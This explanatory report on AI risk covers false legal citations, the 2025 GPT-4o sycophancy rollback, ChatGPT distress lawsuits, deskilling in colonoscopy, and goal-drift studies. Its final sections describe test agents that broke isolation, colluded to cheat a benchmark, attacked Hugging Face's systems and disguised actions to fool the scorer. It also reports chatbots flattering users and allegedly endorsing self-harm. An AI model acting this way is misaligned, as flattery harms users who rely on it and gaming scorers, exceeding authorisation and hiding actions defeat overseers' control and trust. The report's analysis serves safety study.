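Some of this fall is probably temporary, because cases can enter the database long after the decision. Vaquill (2026), a company blog, recorded a total of 2,184 cases on 10 October. The database had gained another 150 by the time of Robert's article, but only 117 cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier periods.

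LawDistrict found that people representing themselves, rather than lawyers, accounted for 60% of the American cases. Both groups mostly used ordinary chatbots, especially ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). When the database held 1,600 cases, 1,116 were from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. These counts partly reflect where court records are easiest to search.

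The biggest gap in the data is the number of filings that people prepared with AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This rate is a poor measure of the risk to people who use AI, because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used it.

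Suppose there were 100,000 AI-assisted filings in the first quarter of 2026 and 150,000 in the third. The rate of documented cases would have fallen from 4.6 to 2.5 per 1,000 filings, a much larger improvement than the raw count suggests. If the number of AI-assisted filings had instead dropped to 75,000, the rate would have risen to 5.0. The first possibility is more plausible. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, but we can't tell from this how many filings they helped to write.

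Like other incident records, the database is incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law blog, notes that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. A fall in the count could also mean that errors have become harder to notice. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) cites a federal appeals court's remark that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law.

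Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. He may be right, but we can't tell from his database without knowing how many filings were AI-assisted.

### When a more accurate model leaves more errors

If a law firm replaces its AI model with a more accurate one, the number of errors that reach a court will not necessarily fall, because people may check the new model's output less.

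| | Errors in 1,000 answers | Share caught | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| New model | 20 | 40% | 12 |

The new model makes one fifth as many errors, but the lawyers miss 60% of them instead of 10%, so slightly more errors get through. To do as well as before, the firm's lawyers would have to catch at least half of the new model's errors.

Scoring hallucination by the model's error rate would show a large improvement, while scoring overreliance by how much the lawyers missed would show a serious decline. The residual risk has barely changed, but neither score shows this. If the firm entered the 12 remaining errors in its risk register under both headings, it would seem to have 24.

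A false citation reaches the court only if the model produces it and the lawyers miss it, so ranking the two failures makes little sense here. Halving the model's errors from 20 to 10 would leave six in the filings (10 × 60%), and so would halving the share that lawyers miss from 60% to 30% (20 × 30%). The firm should choose whichever costs less, or do some of each.

Court cases provide only anecdotal evidence on whether people check less as models become more accurate. The Kansas case supports the idea. The local lawyer had noticed and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, but he let through the false citations in the later brief, which were complete and properly formatted. If people check because they see mistakes, a model that makes fewer visible mistakes will receive less scrutiny.

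The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reports that a law clerk found invented quotations in a brief drafted by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. It contained more false quotations, and the judge fined him $1,000. The lawyer had just seen the model fail, so a long record of accuracy can't explain his trust. He may have assumed that a corrected draft needed no second check.

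Time pressure and inexperience are other possible explanations, and both seem to fit the Kansas drafter better than complacency. The database excludes lawyers who found and removed false citations before filing, so it can't be used to calculate what share of errors people catch. The falling count is weak evidence against the most pessimistic view, since it suggests that better models may have reduced errors overall despite any loss of vigilance.

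### Who has to fix it

The AI Incident Database lists *Farris* as one incident. It names Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, among the alleged developers and the lawyer among the alleged deployers. The table shows the remedy that goes with each label.

| Label | Who acts | Remedy | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Developer | A more accurate model, better search, more willingness to say "I don't know" | The errors that remain |
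| Overreliance | Lawyer or firm | A duty to check every citation | People who lack the time, skill or access to check |

Robert quotes Charlotin as saying that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue", which implies that developers should fix them. American courts have mostly held lawyers responsible instead. The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tool they use, even if it comes from a trusted legal publisher. In *Farris*, it removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

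The courts' position is reasonable for lawyers. A lawyer is paid to know the law, can usually look up a decision in minutes, and signs the brief. The duty also works without a better model. But the duty is harder on people who represent themselves, who may not know how to search for case law or be able to afford a subscription. They would gain more from a chatbot that cited only cases it could find.

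A ban on AI can fail to prevent false citations. In the Kansas case, the lead lawyer's firm already prohibited AI for court documents, but the ban did not cover the drafter, who worked elsewhere. The drafter promised never to use AI to find case law again. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas called this promise "insufficient" because it did not ensure that anyone would check citations, and ordered both men to submit specific procedures.

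Checking citations with an AI model can also fail. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked it himself. Of the 60 cases the brief cited, 14 did not exist. He kept filing false citations after the court challenged him, and the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. The judge later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Repeated AI review adds little if the reviewing model has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the text.

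Ordinary software can do part of the work more reliably by looking up each citation in a database of real decisions and searching the text for each quotation. LawDistrict's figures suggest that catching every invented case and false quotation would remove about 15 of the new model's 20 errors. Most of the other five would be real cases that the brief misdescribed, and a person would have to read the decisions to find them. Misdescriptions may make up a larger share of errors than these figures suggest, because LawDistrict could count only those that somebody had noticed.

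Courts cannot rely on opposing lawyers or judges to catch the remaining false citations. In the case Mondaq describes, the opposing lawyers missed them too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order citing a non-existent decision after a law clerk used an AI tool. An appeals court gave the case to another judge in October 2026.

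A law firm could list "false legal authority reaches a court" as a single entry in its risk register, with hallucination and missed checks as the two causes and a person responsible for each. It could test its AI tool on questions with known answers, and plant a few false citations in internal drafts to see how many its lawyers catch. Repeating both tests after each model update would show whether any drop in the tool's errors outweighed any drop in the lawyers' checking.

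## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, its most widely used model at the time, that agreed with users far too readily. The company withdrew it within days. People who ask a chatbot for its opinion of their business plan or marriage can't look up whether that opinion is sound, the way a lawyer can look up a citation, so they rely on the model to disagree when they are wrong.

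This fault is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by giving answers that look better to the person judging them but aren't. Sycophancy is a propensity of the model, while emotional reliance is a form of overreliance. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for people who may be attached to a chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A flattering model probably encourages this, but people can also become attached to one that doesn't flatter them.

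### What changed in training

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail.

In post-training, OpenAI uses several "reward signals" to score the model's responses and trains the model to give more high-scoring ones. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

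Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The invented example below shows how this could happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two separate changes each add ten percentage points to the weight of user feedback.

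| Version | Weight of user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| With either change alone | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| With both changes | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If a developer tested each change separately, the honest answer would score higher both times, but the two changes together would make training favour flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

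### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update, including an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff who know the company's rules for model behaviour talk to the model at length | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
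| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Included no specific test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the results were good and users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

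The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained on approval ratings tends to do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers haven't improved.

In OpenAI's defence, the testers' concerns were vague and mostly about tone and style. A company that stopped every release when a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle, so delaying it by a week or two to find out what was bothering the testers would probably have done little harm.

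### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend it monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that many users posted screenshots of fawning replies. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

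By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could act this fast because it runs the model on its own servers, whereas a developer cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Even so, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had not announced the update, so people had no particular reason to be more cautious about ChatGPT's advice that weekend.

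### Why no test blocked the release

OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance. But none of this work had produced a test that a new version had to pass before release.

The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. Earlier that month it had removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. An organisation can therefore recognise a risk, write a rule against it and employ people to study it, and still have no check that would stop a release because of it.

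OpenAI also said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A flattering answer does more damage when someone is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than when they want help with a spreadsheet.

An outside ranking would not have helped much either. The experts in the MIT survey later ranked overreliance only 20th of 24 risks by mean severity.

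### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI made several commitments:

- to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good
- to add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- to give more weight to expert testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early
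- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The first commitment addresses the April decision most directly, because it lets a tester's concern outweigh good metrics. It still depends on managers being willing to delay a popular product when a tester feels something is wrong.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose from several personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that has made them more isolated. A choice of personalities could also bring back the sycophancy if the people most vulnerable to flattery choose the most agreeable one.

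OpenAI announced only in October 2025 that it was adding tests for emotional reliance, and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models.

### How many users show signs of distress

That announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week, but didn't give the total number of users. The numbers below are based on Dataconomy's figure of more than 800 million users a week. For example, 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

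| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows to get 2.96 million would count them twice. If the groups overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million.

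OpenAI warns that these signs are hard to detect and that small differences in method can change the figures considerably. To find most of the real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. If 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and OpenAI's software found 80% of them but also flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. About 640,000 of these would be real cases and 560,000 would be false alarms. The software would miss another 160,000 people at risk.

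The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already in crisis. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use it, or who use different versions.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also compares the newest version of GPT-5 with the August version. On a set of difficult conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% for mental health and from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote the standards and an automated system did the scoring, so these results need outside confirmation. Clinicians who reviewed responses also preferred the new model to GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

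### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The lawsuits against OpenAI cover much more than the April update. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes a March 2025 reply in which the chatbot told him it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "still your friend". OpenAI denies responsibility, saying he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

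The reply predates the April update. If the family's account is correct, the rollback could not have solved the problem, because earlier versions of GPT-4o had it too.

Seven more parties sued in November 2025. In February 2026, a California court coordinated 12 cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm. By June, the California proceeding included at least 18 related lawsuits, and Florida had become the first US state to sue, as IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports. Some plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement.

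Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) describes a later case involving trust in medical advice. The parents of a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT helped her stop her seizure medicine and advised her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older model and that newer ones are better at recognising emergencies.

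On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Liability remained unresolved in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

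Like other incident records, the lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, since families can sue only if they find the conversations.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected. Some preferred GPT-4o's style, while others said they had lost a companion. Because of these objections, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in mid-February 2026.

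These objections are hard to interpret. Some people may have depended on GPT-4o in a way that harmed them, and others may have found real comfort in it. Losing it suddenly may also have harmed some users. A company that measures success by user approval would have kept the model in either case, so it needs other evidence to distinguish harmful dependence from real comfort.

### Endoscopists who work without AI again

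Overreliance can also weaken a professional's skills, even when the AI system works well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

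*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

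| Examinations | Adenomas found in | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 226 of 795 patients | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 145 of 648 patients | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 186 of 734 patients | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

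The software's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. In the table, the rate was 2.9 points higher on days with the software than on days without it, but still 3.1 points below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

But AI may not have caused the whole decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have worked faster and missed more, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The patients also differed between the two periods, though adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. The number of advanced adenomas per examination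 hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

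| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would reassure a hospital that is considering removing its software, but it matters less to one that uses AI every day and worries about a sudden outage.

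*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is. A hospital should therefore list loss of skill as a plausible risk, but it cannot yet reliably quantify it.

### Why tests before release miss rare and gradual harms

Rare harms are hard to detect in a small test. Suppose an update raises the weekly share of users with signs of emotional reliance from 0.15% to 0.18%. If a company gives the old version to 10,000 users and the new one to another 10,000, it should expect about 15 cases in the first group and 18 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The company would need about 290,000 users in each group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Yet among 800 million users, the same increase would affect another 240,000 people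 each week. A risk committee that scores likelihood per user will therefore rank this harm much lower than one that counts the people affected.

Gradual harms are hard to see because each step is small. In the Polish study, each doctor performed an average of 34 examinations without AI in the second period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate. Nobody would notice a difference of two patients over three months, and each examination would seem normal.

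Signs of danger in a chatbot conversation can also be spread across many messages. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations as something the company needed to improve. OpenAI has since worked on recognising such scattered signs. In its tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without this feature. An ordinary preference test would therefore have given the company no reason to add it.

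### Monitoring that can find them

Different harms need different kinds of monitoring after release.

| Harm | How to look for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Ask the same question with opposite opinions from the user, and see whether the answer changes | Finds only the forms of flattery that testers think of |
| Rare crises | Scan conversations automatically and have clinicians review a sample | False alarms, and the loss of privacy |
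| Growing emotional reliance | Follow volunteers for months and compare different versions of the model | Slow, and the people most at risk may not volunteer |
| Loss of skill | Measure regularly how well people work without AI | Takes staff time and needs results from before AI arrived |

The first test takes little enough effort that a developer can run it before every release and repeat it afterwards. The others need many users or a long time, so a developer could release an update in stages and keep some users on the old version for comparison. OpenAI released the April update to everyone in two days, which left no users on the old version to compare against.

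A developer also can't see most of what happens outside the conversation, such as whether someone has stopped seeing friends or a doctor has become less careful. Deployers are better placed to measure loss of skill, but a hospital has to record its doctors' unaided performance before it introduces AI software, or it will have nothing to compare later results with. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a decline only because the four centres had records from before the software arrived.

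## Goal drift in agents and the Hugging Face breach

The hospital's committee could only guess how likely goal drift was, because its members had never seen it happen. Researchers can produce it in simulations, which helps show when it occurs and which models are prone to it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke the rules of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goal drift is one of several ways to describe the breach, and each would call for a different fix.

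### Problems that resemble goal drift

Suppose an inspector finds that the hospital's pharmacy agent has stopped reordering the antidote. The inspector can't tell from the empty shelf alone whether the cause was goal drift (the agent's gradual departure from its goal) or another problem in the table.

| Problem | What happened in the pharmacy | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | The agent ordered the antidote for months, then came to treat the budget as its whole task | Reminders of the goal, and checks over time |
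| Wrongly specified goal | The hospital told the agent to stock "frequently used" medicines | Better instructions |
| Reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task) | The hospital scores the agent by the number of shortage alerts, so it switches off the alert for the antidote | A better score |
| Deception | The agent reports that the antidote is on order when it isn't | Independent checks of its reports |

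Only goal drift requires a change over time, so an inspector needs records from early in the task to detect it. The problems can also occur together, as when an agent switches off an alert to improve its score and then hides what it did.

### An agent in charge of a fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent received a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned, and had to choose between stocks that served that goal and stocks that served profit. The researchers judged the agents by their trades and made no claims about the models' internal workings.

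In one test, the agent managed the fund for 30 simulated quarters while reading news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy clients. These put pressure on it to change course, but no message directly told it to adopt a different goal. In another test, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions for ten quarters.

Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For drift by action, they compared the share of available money the agent invested in the right stocks with the share in a baseline run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% in the baseline run to 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. For drift by inaction, they compared the share of the final portfolio made up of stocks the agent should have sold with the same share in the baseline run.

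Drift by inaction captures failures that drift by action misses. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of oil stocks when the temporary phase ends. The agent then invests $5 million a quarter in clean companies for ten quarters but never sells the oil stocks. Its drift by action is zero because it invested all the new money correctly. But if prices stay the same, oil stocks still make up $100 million of the $150 million fund, so its drift by inaction is about 0.67 against a baseline with no oil.

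| Model | 30 quarters of pressure, plain instruction to maximise profit | Return from a temporary goal, emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 0.9 by action | None by action in 240 runs; slight by inaction in the hardest tests |
| GPT-4o | Over 0.9 by action | Substantial |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 by action | Almost none by action without added pressure, but more by inaction as the temporary phase got longer |
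| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 by action | Substantial after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst models in the first test and the best in the second. The emphatic instruction, which told the agent that it had a "one and only" goal, greatly reduced drift under pressure in every model. A developer therefore can't say which model drifts least without knowing how customers will word their instructions.

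The rule of thumb from the hospital example suggests a drift rate below about 1.25% (3/240), since there was no drift in 240 runs. But that applies only to this simulation, and a small change to it changed the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did drift by action when it took over a record of decisions that GPT-4o mini had made in the temporary phase.

This fits the researchers' main explanation, that agents copy patterns from their own earlier work. In most cases, agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, so a long record alone doesn't explain the problem. When the researchers filled the record with meaningless replies, the agents increasingly failed at the real task. Most of the correlations behind the pattern-copying explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They also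 advise against using their simulation to compare later models, because it was already too easy for the best model tested.

### Newer models can inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure and with an emphatic instruction, they showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. A committee that knew only this result might remove goal drift from its risk register.

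The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, and it drifted from the goal. Each newer model then took over for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally moved even further from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to it. After a longer test with a temporary goal, GPT-5.1 was the only model that always returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, as in the oil example.

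This matters to an organisation that replaces the model in a system but keeps the system's memory. If the hospital's discharge assistant has learned from its notes to omit test results, a better model that reads the same notes may omit them too. Testing the new model with an empty memory would not reveal this.

A simple test of whether a model obeys its system prompt is a poor substitute for testing goal drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in its system prompt and a contradictory goal in the next message. Only the two GPT-5 models kept to the system prompt better than Qwen3, yet Qwen3 drifted badly in other tests.

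They also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of insured-uninsured pairs that the agent put in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four pairs, so placing only one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones scores 2/4 = 0.5. Most models recovered from inherited drift better here than in the fund, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler.

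In that emergency room, an agent that drifts may save lives. A drift score measures how closely an agent follows its instructions, so a hospital has to judge separately whether the instructions are safe. Menon and colleagues also warn that an agent that strongly resists drift could be harder to correct.

The agents in these experiments had only two goals, and the right answer at each step was fairly clear. Real tasks involve more trade-offs, and nobody knows how much agents drift when doing them.

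### A taxonomy of strategic behaviour

Goal drift is usually unintentional in these experiments. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, classify behaviour that looks more calculated, in which a model uses its reasoning to serve objectives that may conflict with the user's. The team works at Amazon. Its taxonomy has seven categories, divided into 20 subcategories:

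- reward hacking
- deception
- evaluation gaming, or manipulating performance in safety tests
- subversion of control measures
- sabotage of research
- influence operations
- manipulation of successor systems

This list has no separate category for goal drift, so an organisation that used nothing else could overlook an agent that lost track of its task without any strategic intent.

To test for these risks, the researchers wrote two or three example scenarios for each suitable pairing of a risk with a type of situation, such as a negotiation or a long-term plan. One AI agent wrote new scenarios from the examples, and another rejected those that were unrealistic or too similar to earlier ones. Other agents turned the accepted scenarios into prompts and wrote a checklist for each. The checklists covered both the model's answer and its written reasoning, and gave stronger evidence more weight.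 For example, an outright lie had a weight of 1.0, while supporting evidence, such as ignoring an ethical concern, had a weight of 0.8 to 0.85.

Kumarage and colleagues built more than 1,000 scenarios and tested 11 reasoning models with public weights. Detection rates ranged from 14.45% to 72.72%, with large improvements between generations. They suggest that newer models may be getting better at recognising tests, even though the prompts never mentioned a test.

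The taxonomy is useful for finding what a developer has forgotten to test, but less useful for counting incidents, because one incident can belong in several categories, as the Hugging Face breach did.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing two models with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

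One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

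OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they began working together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which took place mainly between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, read limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

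The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. A committee that scored severity by the harm done would rate it much lower than one that considered what agents with the same access could have deleted or published.

### What the agents appeared to be after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have regarded this as cheating. METR's later findings changed both parts of this early account.

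The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they had.

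METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other attempts. When METR counted every motive an agent expressed, those totals rose to 97 and 89. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. The two accounts differ in emphasis, and many agents clearly had both aims.

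The agents' written reasoning also shows that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but METR found that such doubts very rarely changed what agents did.

These findings have limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. The records were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the analysis was misleading. The figures for motives are therefore rough estimates.

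### Which label fits

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face first disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. For Hugging Face, this was a security incident. OpenAI later called the agents' conduct reward hacking, and other labels also fit the same events.

| Label | Evidence for it | What it would put first | What it would leave unexplained |
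|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | Agents left a test environment and entered another company's systems | Stronger containment | Why the agents tried to leave |
| Cyber capability | Agents succeeded against a real company | Tighter limits on who can use the model, and for what | Why they used the skill on a target nobody had assigned |
| Reward hacking | Agents wanted a passing score on tasks they could not do | Fixing the tasks and the rewards in training | Why some agents gave up their own chance of passing |
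| Goal drift | Other agents' messages drew them into work outside their task | Monitoring long tasks and communication between agents | Why many were trying to cheat before they read any messages |

Reward hacking best explains how the episode began. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

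Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found in its review that cheating increased during the training runs that led to the research model. OpenAI also believes that the agents' unauthorised messages developed from training with an approved collaboration tool. As with emergent misalignment, behaviour learned in one setting appeared in another.

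But reward hacking doesn't fully explain how the attack spread. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results might help the group. Many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Others still had large budgets left and gave in to pressure from their peers. OpenAI says that messages caused models "to deviate from their goal", which is close to a definition of goal drift. This influence also resembles the way newer models inherited drift from GPT-4o mini's decisions, although nobody has measured a drift score for these agents.

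Agents also disguised actions in about 7% of the records METR reviewed, apparently as small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two examined different records. The agents reasoned about tricking an automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people, but the disguised actions could still mislead an investigator who relies on the same records.

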